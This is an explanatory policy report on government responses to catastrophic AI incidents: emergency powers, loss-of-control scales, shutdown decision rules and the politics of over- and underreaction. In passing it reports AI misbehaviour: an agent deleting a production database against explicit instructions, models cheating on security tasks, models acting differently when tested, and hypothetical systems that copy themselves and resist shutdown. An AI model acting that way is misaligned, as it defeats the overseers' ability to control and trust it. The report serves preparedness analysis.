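# How governments respond to catastrophic AI incidents: emergency powers, overreaction and failed coordination

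## What an AI emergency is and who has to respond

An AI emergency is an event, linked to an artificial intelligence system, that causes or imminently threatens severe harm and requires governments to act faster than ordinary procedure allows. It might be an outbreak of a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help, a cyberattack that a software agent launched without being told to, or the failure of an AI service that hospitals and banks rely on. Governments can respond with public warnings, limits on who may use a system, or a shutdown order, which requires a company to stop running a model or offering it. These steps often rely on emergency powers, which give governments legal authority to act immediately and to shorten or postpone the usual review.

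Some people fear that an AI emergency will cause panic and lead to state controls that outlast the danger, while others fear that governments will wait until nobody can contain the harm. Both fears depend on what counts as an emergency and who can notice one.

China's general law on emergencies, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), has a definition close to the one above. It covers sudden events that cause, or may cause, serious harm to society and that require emergency measures. An emergency can therefore exist before anyone has died. The term "catastrophic incident" is narrower and covers only events with deaths or damage on the scale of a major disaster.

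### Catastrophic and systemic incidents

California set numerical thresholds for that scale in Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

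Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, ask how China's disaster system could apply to AI. They expect an AI catastrophe to kill at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars' worth of damage, which they call consistent with both California's SB 53 and the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. The match with the Chinese plan looks loose, since its thresholds and California's share only a rough order of magnitude. In an earlier edition of the plan, *国家自然灾害救助应急预案*, drafted by the Ministry of Civil Affairs, the top response level starts at 200 deaths in one province, and the lowest of the four levels starts at 30. An incident that killed 60 people would pass California's threshold but reach only the third level in China. That edition has no threshold for financial damage, but a million people evacuated or needing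 emergency aid is enough for the top level, whatever the death toll. China's State Council issued a revised plan in February 2024, again with four levels, but its announcement gives no figures for them.

A systemic incident is one whose harm spreads because many services depend on the same system or on one another. Suppose that a hospital group, a card-payment firm and a freight company all use one model from one provider. A faulty update makes the model return wrong answers, and scheduling, fraud checks and deliveries fail on the same morning, although the three firms have never dealt with each other. Each firm's loss may be modest, and a regulator that watches a single industry would notice only a local fault. SB 53 would not count the event at any size, since a faulty service is not among its three kinds of conduct. (European Union rules use "systemic risk" in another sense, for the gravest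 dangers of general-purpose models.)

### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the effective control of its developer, its operator and the authorities. Definitions in the literature vary considerably. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues define it as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

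At the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, replace the single condition with a scale. They sort events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The scale has three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
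- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They started with the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, then adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment set the threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at only $100 million. Using that threshold instead would have moved many events from deviation to bounded loss of control.

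RAND's definition depends on whether oversight failed, while Apollo's depends on how much harm followed and how hard it was to stop. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. Oversight had plainly failed, but people regained control without trouble. On Apollo's scale this is a deviation. Whether it meets RAND's definition depends on whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic", and reasonable officials could disagree about that. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, which Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. It requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude the database case.

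Apollo's scale is the most useful of these for a government that wants a proportionate response, though its evidence is thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and judged only 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then used the same estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes of their graph show the same measurement. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so there are no examples near the $1.4 billion line, even though officials are likely to face smaller events first. Officials also can't simply read off an event's degree while it is under way, because persistence is about how hard the harm will be to stop. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

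### Three causes, three responses

The cause of an incident matters as much as its size, because a measure that ends one kind of emergency can be useless or harmful in another.

In a case of misuse, people have used a working system for a harmful purpose. Responders have to block the accounts, find the users, warn the likely targets and close the gap in the model's safeguards, which is partly police work. Switching off the model prevents the next attempt, but anyone who has already copied instructions for a weapon will still have them.

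When an AI system acts without authorization, there may be no culprit to arrest, so responders have to contain the system itself by revoking its passwords, cutting off its computing power and network access, and looking for copies. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial cases from accidental ones. In an adversarial case, the system works against the people trying to stop it, and responders need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from isolating one system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, electric power. They must also remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, since a dormant copy could restart the incident. In an accidental case, such as several automated systems reacting to one another in an escalating loop, breaking the connection between them may be enough.

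When a service that others depend on fails, responders have nearly the opposite aim, which is to restore the service or move its users to a substitute. A shutdown order would make the harm worse. This cause has received less legal attention than the others. SB 53 leaves it out, while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering it. Zhang and colleagues note that the code sets a two-day reporting deadline for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

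Real events may combine the causes. A criminal might direct an AI agent that then goes beyond its instructions, and the resulting damage might shut down a service that thousands of firms use.

### The four phases of emergency management

Emergency planners commonly divide their work into prevention, warning, response and recovery. China's emergency law has a chapter on each, and Zhang and colleagues apply the scheme to AI. Prevention includes setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and deciding beforehand what safeguards each one requires. For warning, they propose regular tests of models, monitoring of suspicious queries, and cooperation with computing providers to spot an AI system that is copying itself. Response means limiting harm by repairing the fault, restricting access to the model or suspending it. Recovery includes investigations that look for failures without punishing those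 who report them, and exercises that replay past incidents.

The rest of this report focuses mainly on response, although much of what a government can do in that phase depends on what it did earlier. Gruetzemacher also puts a separate verification step between detection and response. That step is worth naming separately for AI because officials may receive a credible alarm and have no way to check it.

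### Who can see and do what in the first hours

| Responder | What it can see | What it can do in the first hours |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | User queries, model outputs, internal logs, test results | Block accounts, restrict or withdraw the model, return to an earlier version |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, computing use, network traffic; often not the content of the work | Suspend machines or accounts, preserve records |
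| Infrastructure operator | Physical effects and faults in its own systems | Disconnect the AI tool, switch to manual control or a backup |
| Regulator | Company reports and answers to its questions | Demand information, warn other firms, issue orders where the law allows |
| Security agency | Intelligence on hostile groups and foreign networks | Warn targets, help trace the source, disrupt an attacker's servers |
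| Head of government | Briefings from all the others | Invoke emergency powers, settle disputes between agencies, call foreign leaders |
| Foreign governments | Harm, companies and data centres on their own territory | Act against systems there, share evidence, block a service |

No single responder has all the information and control needed to handle an AI emergency. The operator of a power grid may see the harm first but be unable to tell that a model caused it. The developer may have logs that explain the harm but not know that any grid is in trouble. Developers cannot withdraw copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and a cloud provider can stop only what runs on its own machines. A head of government has the broadest authority but the least direct knowledge of what is happening.

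Reporting laws should bring these views together, but their deadlines are long for that purpose. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. A company could meet any of these deadlines after the decisive hours had passed. California's report form also requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and the state may forward a report to the federal government but does not have to. A sensible company would call before the deadline, but it may not know whom to call, so Zhang and colleagues want developers and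 authorities to set up dedicated channels in advance.

### Attribution, speed and evidence

AI emergencies pose difficulties that floods and epidemics do not, beginning with attribution. If a power company's control system fails overnight, the cause might be a criminal with an AI tool, an agent acting alone or a plain software fault. To tell these apart, investigators need prompts, logs and login records, which they seldom have in the first hours. Open-source models make attribution harder still because, as Somani and colleagues point out, people can run and modify them with little oversight. The cause also matters legally, since under SB 53 an AI cyberattack by itself can count towards a catastrophic risk only if no human meaningfully oversaw it.

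Speed is another difficulty. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases, modeled on stock-market trading halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. Trading halts respond to prices and reactor shutdowns to physical readings, but nobody has agreed on which measurement should stop an AI system. Gruetzemacher also holds that a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. Such a mechanism would presumably sometimes stop harmless systems. But waiting is also dangerous because, as Somani and colleagues note, containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A few hours would make no difference in slower losses of control, such as a growing dependence on AI systems that people no longer know how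 to do without.

Governments also depend on the developer for evidence. Detection currently relies on tests before release and on companies' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators, and Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record. Of the 20 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, according to Zhang and colleagues. An official deciding whether to shut down a model will therefore be questioning the company that would lose revenue from the shutdown. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company can still respond slowly or leave out information without lying. A company can also raise a false alarm in good faith,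 and officials who cannot inspect the logs will have difficulty recognising either a false alarm or a false reassurance.

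## How to tell overreaction from underreaction

Officials have to choose a response even when they cannot tell a false alarm from a real one. An overreaction is a response whose expected harms, including financial ones, outweigh its expected benefits on the evidence available when officials chose it, or whose harms are much greater than those of an equally effective alternative. An underreaction is a failure to take a measure whose expected benefits outweighed its harms on the evidence then available. Both definitions apply to the choice and not its outcome, although most public arguments about a response begin with the outcome.

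### Maor's theory of disproportionate policy

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has written about policy overreaction and underreaction since 2012. In *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change*, Maor, Tosun and Jordan (2017) call a response proportionate when its costs fit its benefits and its means fit its ends. An overreaction imposes costs too high for its benefits. An underreaction brings less net benefit than a different policy would have.

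Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, gives a formula for underreaction:

NetU_A − NetU_C < 0

NetU_A is the net utility of the policy the government adopted, or its benefits minus its costs. NetU_C is the net utility that a sufficient and timely response would have had. Suppose a ministry warns hospitals about a faulty AI system, and the warning has a net benefit of $3 billion, while a prompt restriction would have had one of $10 billion. NetU_A minus NetU_C is then minus $7 billion, so the ministry underreacted even though its warning helped.

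Maor adds in a footnote that the formula applies equally to overreaction. A negative result means only that the government could have done better. To tell whether it did too much or too little, one has to check whether the better policy was weaker or stronger than the one it chose. Maor also counts subjective costs and benefits, including how people perceive a policy, so a shutdown that calmed a frightened public would have a benefit even if the model had been harmless.

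Maor sorts underreactions by whether policymakers have estimated the risk accurately and by what holds them back. The obstacles may be the rules and habits of their own organisation, or courts, legislatures and other powerful actors outside it.

| | Obstacles mainly inside the organisation | Obstacles mainly outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers estimate the risk accurately | Directed underreaction: small steps in the right direction | Forced underreaction: policymakers give way to outside pressure and make minor adjustments |
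| Policymakers underestimate the risk | Symbolic underreaction: expressions of support and surface changes | No action |

The remedy depends on the type of underreaction. Better evidence about a dangerous model could correct a symbolic underreaction, because the officials have misjudged the risk. It would do little to change the response of an agency that already understands the danger but holds back because it expects the developer to sue.

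Governments also respond disproportionately on purpose. In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (2018), Maor describes an "overreaction doctrine", which commits a government to a goal whatever the cost, and an "underreaction doctrine", which limits the response according to its cost and leaves room for compromise. He thinks deliberate overreaction sometimes succeeds, citing the $700 billion US bank rescue of 2008 and Mario Draghi's promise in 2012 that the European Central Bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. It seems doubtful that these were overreactions. If a promise ends a panic because of its size, ending the panic is one of its benefits, and the benefits may have justified the costs.

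The tactic would also have limited use in an AI emergency. A bank run depends on what depositors believe, so an overwhelming promise can stop it. The same promise might reassure customers after an AI fault brought down a payment network, but it would have no effect on a pathogen or a self-copying program.

### Sound decisions and bad outcomes

Maor's formula compares a policy's results with those of a policy nobody tried. In his encyclopedia article *Disproportionate policy response*, he concedes that this counterfactual is problematic. If officials shut down a model and no disaster follows, the shutdown may have prevented one or been pointless, and the aftermath could look the same either way.

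It helps to judge whether a decision was sound when officials made it separately from how it turned out. A household that pays for fire insurance and never has a fire has spent money but hasn't made a mistake. *Incomplete assessments*, an article on evaluating Covid-19 policies, allows for this distinction in its use of Maor's framework. Its test of proportionality includes the available evidence as well as the scale of the problem and the wider consequences of the response.

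Maor and colleagues point out that people may consider a response disproportionate at first and proportionate later. New evidence is a good reason to change a policy, but it does not prove that the earlier decision was wrong. Still, officials should be judged on the evidence they could have obtained quickly and cheaply, as well as the evidence they had. For example, an agency that never asked a developer for its logs cannot excuse a bad decision by saying that it had not seen them.

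### A rule for deciding

A simple rule from decision theory makes the first of those judgments more exact. Let p be the probability that the harm will occur if the government does nothing, L the size of the loss, e the share of the loss that a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, but the government pays C whether or not the danger was real. The measure is worth taking if it lowers the total:

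p × (1 − e) × L + C < p × L

This simplifies to:

p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives C ÷ (e × L), the lowest probability at which the measure is worth taking.

Suppose that an AI agent may be spreading through the networks of power companies. If it is, the loss will be $1 trillion. Shutting down the model behind it would cost $20 billion and prevent half of the loss. The threshold is then $20 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion), or 4%. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.)

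Officials have to estimate the probability of a real emergency from an alarm. Suppose that 0.5% of situations like this one are real emergencies, and that the alarm goes off in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of harmless situations. In 20,000 such situations, it would go off in 90 of the 100 real emergencies and 995 of the 19,900 harmless situations. Only 90 of the 1,085 alarms would be real, so the probability of an emergency after an alarm is about 8.3%.

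That is twice the threshold, so the shutdown passes. Its expected benefit is about $41.5 billion, which is $21.5 billion more than its cost. Yet about 11 out of 12 such shutdowns would prove unnecessary. After each of those, people would see a $20 billion cost and no emergency, and many would call the shutdown a panic.

If a shutdown and doing nothing are the only options, the decision and its outcome can come apart as follows:

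| Probability when officials decided | What they did | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3%, after an alarm | Shut down the model | There was no emergency | Sound decision, costly outcome |
| 8.3%, after an alarm | Nothing | There was no emergency | Underreaction that did no damage |
| 0.05%, with no alarm | Nothing | Disaster | Sound decision, terrible outcome |
| 1%, after a vague rumour | Shut down the model | The emergency was real | Overreaction that turned out well |

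A shutdown that passes the test may still not be the best choice, because officials usually have other options. Suppose they could block the model from acting on outside networks while people kept using it for conversation. This partial measure would cost $2 billion and prevent 30% of the loss. At a probability of 8.3%, its net benefit would be $22.9 billion, compared with $21.5 billion for the shutdown.

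The shutdown prevents an extra 20% of the loss for an extra $18 billion, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 9%. Officials who have both measures available should do nothing below about 0.7%, impose the partial measure between 0.7% and 9%, and shut down the model above 9%. The 4% threshold no longer affects the choice. Choosing the shutdown at 8.3% would be a mistake but not an overreaction as defined above, because its expected benefit exceeds its cost and the cheaper measure is less effective. Under Maor's formula, it would still be disproportionate, by $1.4 billion.

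In practice, a gap of $1.4 billion would mean very little, because the shutdown would pass the test if it prevented 52% of the loss instead of 50%. The share of situations that are real emergencies matters more. If it were 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the same alarm would imply only about a 3.5% probability of a real emergency, and the shutdown would clearly fail the test. No record of AI emergencies is long enough to tell those two rates apart. Maor limits his theory to risks whose probability people can measure or at least learn about, which would exclude some of the dangers that worry AI researchers most. The rule can't remove this uncertainty, but it can help two people who disagree about a shutdown identify which of the four numbers they dispute.

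### Irreversible harm, waiting and false alarms

When a city loses power, L is the damage done until power returns. Some harms are permanent, and for those L has to include everything people lose in all the years that follow. If that loss were $1,000 trillion, the threshold for the $20 billion shutdown would fall from 4% to 0.004%.

Irreversibility also makes the two mistakes unequal. Officials can lift a shutdown that turns out to be needless and save the rest of its cost, but if they wrongly fail to act, they may have nothing left to protect. This justifies acting at a lower probability than the simple rule suggests, and a government might reasonably pay extra to avoid ruin, as people do when they buy insurance. But the argument works only if officials can undo the restriction. They can end a suspension of a few weeks fairly easily, whereas a long ban may scatter research teams and send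 customers abroad for good.

Sometimes it is better to wait for more information. If an independent laboratory could test the model overnight, with a test as accurate as the alarm and errors unrelated to the alarm's, a second positive result would raise the probability of an emergency from 8.3% to about 62%. A negative result would lower it to about 0.9%. Officials would then order the shutdown only after a positive result, which they would get about 12% of the time. Even if the delay reduced the share of the loss that a shutdown could prevent from 50% to 40%, the expected net benefit of waiting would be $27.5 billion, more than that of imposing either measure at once without further testing. Waiting would stop being worthwhile if the delay reduced that share below about 34%.

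Officials can also impose the $2 billion partial measure overnight while they wait for the second test. If the measure holds the agent back well enough for a later shutdown to prevent the full 50%, the expected net benefit rises to $32.9 billion, not counting any harm that the measure prevents by itself. A cheap restriction is especially valuable when it gives officials time to find out whether they need an expensive one. This benefit depends heavily on the second test being independent. If the laboratory relied on the same developer logs that set off the alarm, another positive result would add little evidence.

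False alarms waste money, and they may also lead people to stop complying. Suppose that every false alarm reduces the effectiveness of the next shutdown by a tenth. After seven false alarms, a shutdown would prevent only about 24% of the loss. The threshold for ordering one would have risen to about 8.4%, so an alarm that implies a probability of 8.3% would no longer justify the order. In this example, there is a 55% chance that the first seven alarms will all be false.

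How quickly compliance falls in practice will depend on the measure. A binding order to three companies needs little public trust, but a request that thousands of firms disconnect a piece of software, or a warning not to use a payment system, needs a lot. Governments should count this loss of trust as part of C, so they have more reason to be careful with public warnings than with quiet orders to a few developers.

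### The precautionary argument

Since nobody knows p, some people would rather not rely on it. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against a serious harm before they have proof that it will occur. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and some of it could be irreversible.
2. Nobody can yet say how likely this is, and proof may come too late to be useful.
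3. A restriction that governments could impose now would make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. When the possible harm is so grave, uncertainty about its probability is no reason to postpone the restriction.
5. Governments should therefore impose the restriction now.

The claim that a restriction would help is factual and easy to take for granted. A pause in one country might achieve little if developers elsewhere carried on. The fourth premise contains the principle itself, and its supporters disagree about how strong it should be. *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, an article prompted by the report of Sweden's Corona Commission, contrasts versions that require precautions to be proportionate with versions that don't. The European Commission has this requirement, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that precautions should be "non-excessive". The Wingspread Statement,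 a 1998 declaration on environmental policy, has no such condition.

With a requirement of proportionality, the argument comes close to the decision rule, because officials still have to weigh a measure's drawbacks against the harm it might prevent, with only a rough idea of the probability. Without the requirement, the argument is open to an objection from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that precautions carry risks too. Shutting down a model might disable software that hospitals rely on, or tools that security teams use to find intruders. A principle that forbids every uncertain risk would forbid both running the model and shutting it down. In Sunstein's view, people believe the principle gives them guidance only because they notice one of the risks and ignore the others. Maor and colleagues also cite his argument that fear is the main cause of overreaction, and add that principles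 such as precaution make overreaction easier.

The decision rule can take this objection into account. If a measure has a probability q of causing a loss M, officials should take it only if:

p × e × L > C + q × M

If the $20 billion shutdown has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion failure elsewhere, its expected cost rises by $5 billion and the threshold rises from 4% to 5%. The shutdown still passes at 8.3%. If the chance of that failure were 5%, the threshold would be 9% and the shutdown would not pass.

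Defenders of precaution can reply by limiting the principle to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. A hospital that loses its scheduling software for a week is in serious trouble but will recover, whereas human extinction is permanent. If only one option risks such an outcome, the risks of the two options no longer cancel out. Sunstein himself has defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks.

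This reply is convincing for a short suspension of a model that has already shown dangerous behaviour, but weaker for a permanent ban, which may have irreversible effects of its own. Some patients would die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped researchers find sooner, and less careful developers abroad might take the lead. The narrower principle also needs a minimum standard of evidence. Otherwise a large enough L would justify almost any measure against any imaginable disaster.

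### Is AI a national emergency?

On December 2, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" that demanded immediate action from Congress. He acknowledged that AI might turn out well without new safeguards, but added, "I would rather be safe than sorry", according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. He based much of his case on expert warnings. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that these included computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades.

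Sanders also said that recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, along with a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, could be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The disruptions support his case only if AI systems caused them. He compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which a health department would shut down. Health inspectors would be acting on illnesses that have already happened and on evidence about one restaurant, whereas Sanders wants to stop a whole class of systems, mainly because of harm that has not yet occurred.

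Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When they announced the bill in September, Sanders's Senate office called the ban permanent and said the United States would seek international agreements to the same effect. The argument from irreversible harm supports the pause more than the ban, for the reasons above.

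Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the congressional session that begins in January. Passing a law is ordinary procedure, not an emergency measure, so it makes more sense to read his speech as a claim that Congress is underreacting to a growing danger.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the speech invoked no emergency powers but that its language could still do harm. It accepted that real AI emergencies, such as a widespread cyberattack, could occur, and warned that declaring one now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment. A single speech probably damages public trust less than a mistaken evacuation or shutdown would, but a formal declaration that proved unfounded could make people doubt the next one.

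The institute's main argument is that requiring government approval for new technology would eliminate "best-case scenarios" along with the worst ones. Its examples of benefits include AI tools that spot hazards at worksites and identify cooling towers likely to harbour Legionnaires' disease. However, a pause in developing more advanced systems would leave those tools running. People would instead go without later improvements, whose value is much harder to estimate. The institute also lists past fears that it considers exaggerated, including the Y2K computer bug and the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 is a good example, but Y2K is a poor one because programmers spent years repairing software before the date, and those repairs may be why so little went wrong.

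The institute wants people to discuss now how to limit government power in a real AI emergency, and it quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark that nothing is as permanent as a temporary emergency. The decision rule supports this concern about emergency measures that last too long. The shutdown in the example above had an expected benefit of $41.5 billion and cost $20 billion. If the cost grew in proportion to the shutdown's length and the benefit stayed the same, the shutdown would become a net loss after a little more than twice its planned length.

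In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) also opposes comprehensive new regulation. He argues that existing laws are adequate with some modifications, and that governments should regulate particular uses of AI in fields such as medicine and communications. This approach may work well for harms that a company can pay for. But criminal and civil cases mostly come after the damage. They could not reverse a permanent loss or compensate the victims of a $1 trillion one, because no developer could pay that much.

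Williams (2026) argues the opposite in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*, published on the day of Sanders's speech. Williams, a former US Army chaplain who teaches ethics, notes that Congress has passed only one AI-specific bill in its current term. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on security tasks. He concludes that voluntary testing offers weak protection and calls for light oversight of low-risk tools, with independent testing and real penalties for powerful systems. Some of his other evidence, such as job cuts and students' dependence on AI, may justify regulation but has little to do with emergencies.

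Williams describes warnings accumulating while the government does little, which resembles Maor's account of underreaction. To show that the government is underreacting, Williams would have to identify a measure that was worth its cost, and he does not estimate what his proposals would cost. Judging by the risk estimates he cites, the cheaper ones could be worth their cost. He mentions that some people in the industry put the chance of catastrophe within a decade above 10%. If the chance were 10% and the loss were $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $100 billion. A testing programme that prevented only a twentieth of that loss would be worth up to $5 billion over the decade, but no measure that cost more than $100 billion would be worthwhile, however effective it was. A long pause in AI development could well cost more than that, so it would be justified only if the potential loss were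 far greater than $1 trillion, as it would be in the extinction that Sanders fears.

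## Why governments delay and then act drastically

Governments often put off spending on prevention until after a disaster, even when it is worth the cost. They may then act within weeks and go too far. The best evidence on the delay comes from floods, storms and earthquakes, which happen often enough for researchers to count.

### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal spending on disasters with votes for the president's party. They used county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They counted payments to farmers for lost crops as relief, for example, and flood control as preparedness. Their main equation had this form:

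vote share = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

Damage and spending are measured per person, on a logarithmic scale, over the three years before each election. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as length of coastline, and the year effect removes national influences, such as the state of the economy. The equation therefore tests whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after unusually high disaster spending there.

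Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the incumbent party about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra put the price of one extra vote at roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for public works such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore be rewarding direct payments, whatever their purpose. This can't be determined from the data, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

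Healy and Malhotra used a second equation to estimate how much preparedness spending saves. When this spending over two election cycles rose by 1%, or about $6.7 million, damage in the next cycle fell by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 within one cycle. Adding the savings from later cycles, and assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, they reached a total of about $15 per dollar spent. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

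The $15 figure is imprecise. The estimate's standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in a single cycle. The figure is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next project on the list would probably save less. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said they would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the reverse. People may not vote the way they answer surveys, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. They suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news.

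The two studies are compatible, because a voter may want flood defences without knowing which president paid for them. If so, governments could reduce the delay by making preparation more visible. Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence for this in Project Impact, a well-publicised scheme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, although other differences between the communities could explain the gap. Much of the preparation for an AI emergency, such as secret tests of models or a list of contacts at cloud providers, would be hard to publicise.

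### Blame avoidance

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit. Officials protecting their careers therefore have a reason to delay shutting down an AI system, because customers would notice the loss the same day but nobody would see the disaster it prevented.

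Take again the $20 billion shutdown that is worth its cost if the probability p of a real emergency is above 4%. The official who decides may be making a different calculation. Let D be the blame for a disaster and F the blame for a needless shutdown, and suppose that the shutdown halves the blame for a disaster as it halves the loss. Ordering it is the safer choice for the official's career if:

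p × 0.5 × D > (1 − p) × F

If voters would blame an official ten times as much for a disaster as for a needless shutdown (the ratios here are invented), the official will wait until the probability of disaster reaches about 17%. After one disaster, voters are likely to forgive caution and punish inaction. If the ratio rises to 100, the official will act at about 2%. The shutdown's own costs and benefits haven't changed, so the right threshold is still 4%. The official therefore underreacts before the disaster and overreacts after it, even while judging the danger correctly.

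The county data only partly support this account. Damage by itself had no significant effect on the vote for the president's party. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that news coverage of the mishandled early response had already formed voters' opinions. If so, officials in an AI emergency have most to fear from looking helpless in the first days, which gives them a strong reason to do something conspicuous.

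### Focusing events and policy windows

A government that has done nothing for years can pass a law in weeks because somebody has usually drafted it already. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three largely separate streams. A "policy window" opens when advocates can attach a proposal to a problem while the political mood favours it. A worrying statistic or a sudden event can open one.

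Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, has studied these "focusing events" since the 1990s. They are rare, and they cause harm or suggest that worse harm could follow. They strike a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most change which issues dominate debate. They can also mobilise interest groups, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it.

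A blackout that an AI agent caused in one city would fit this definition. Slowly growing dependence on AI would not, because it has no date or place. Nor would an AI's escape that the developer reported only to a regulator, because the public would not know about it.

The September 11 attacks show how a crisis can create an opportunity to pass existing proposals. Within weeks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's powers of surveillance and prosecution. According to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks began work more than a year after they happened and reported in 2004. By then, Congress had also created the Department of Homeland Security.

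Birkland admits that researchers can tell how much an event focused attention only by watching what follows, typically over two years. The theory is therefore better at explaining old laws than at forecasting new ones. Birkland adds that an event may produce no change at all.

### Availability cascades

People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example of it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how this habit can reinforce itself. When one person voices alarm, others repeat it, some because they take the alarm as evidence and some because doubting it would look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, so demand for regulation can grow without any new evidence.

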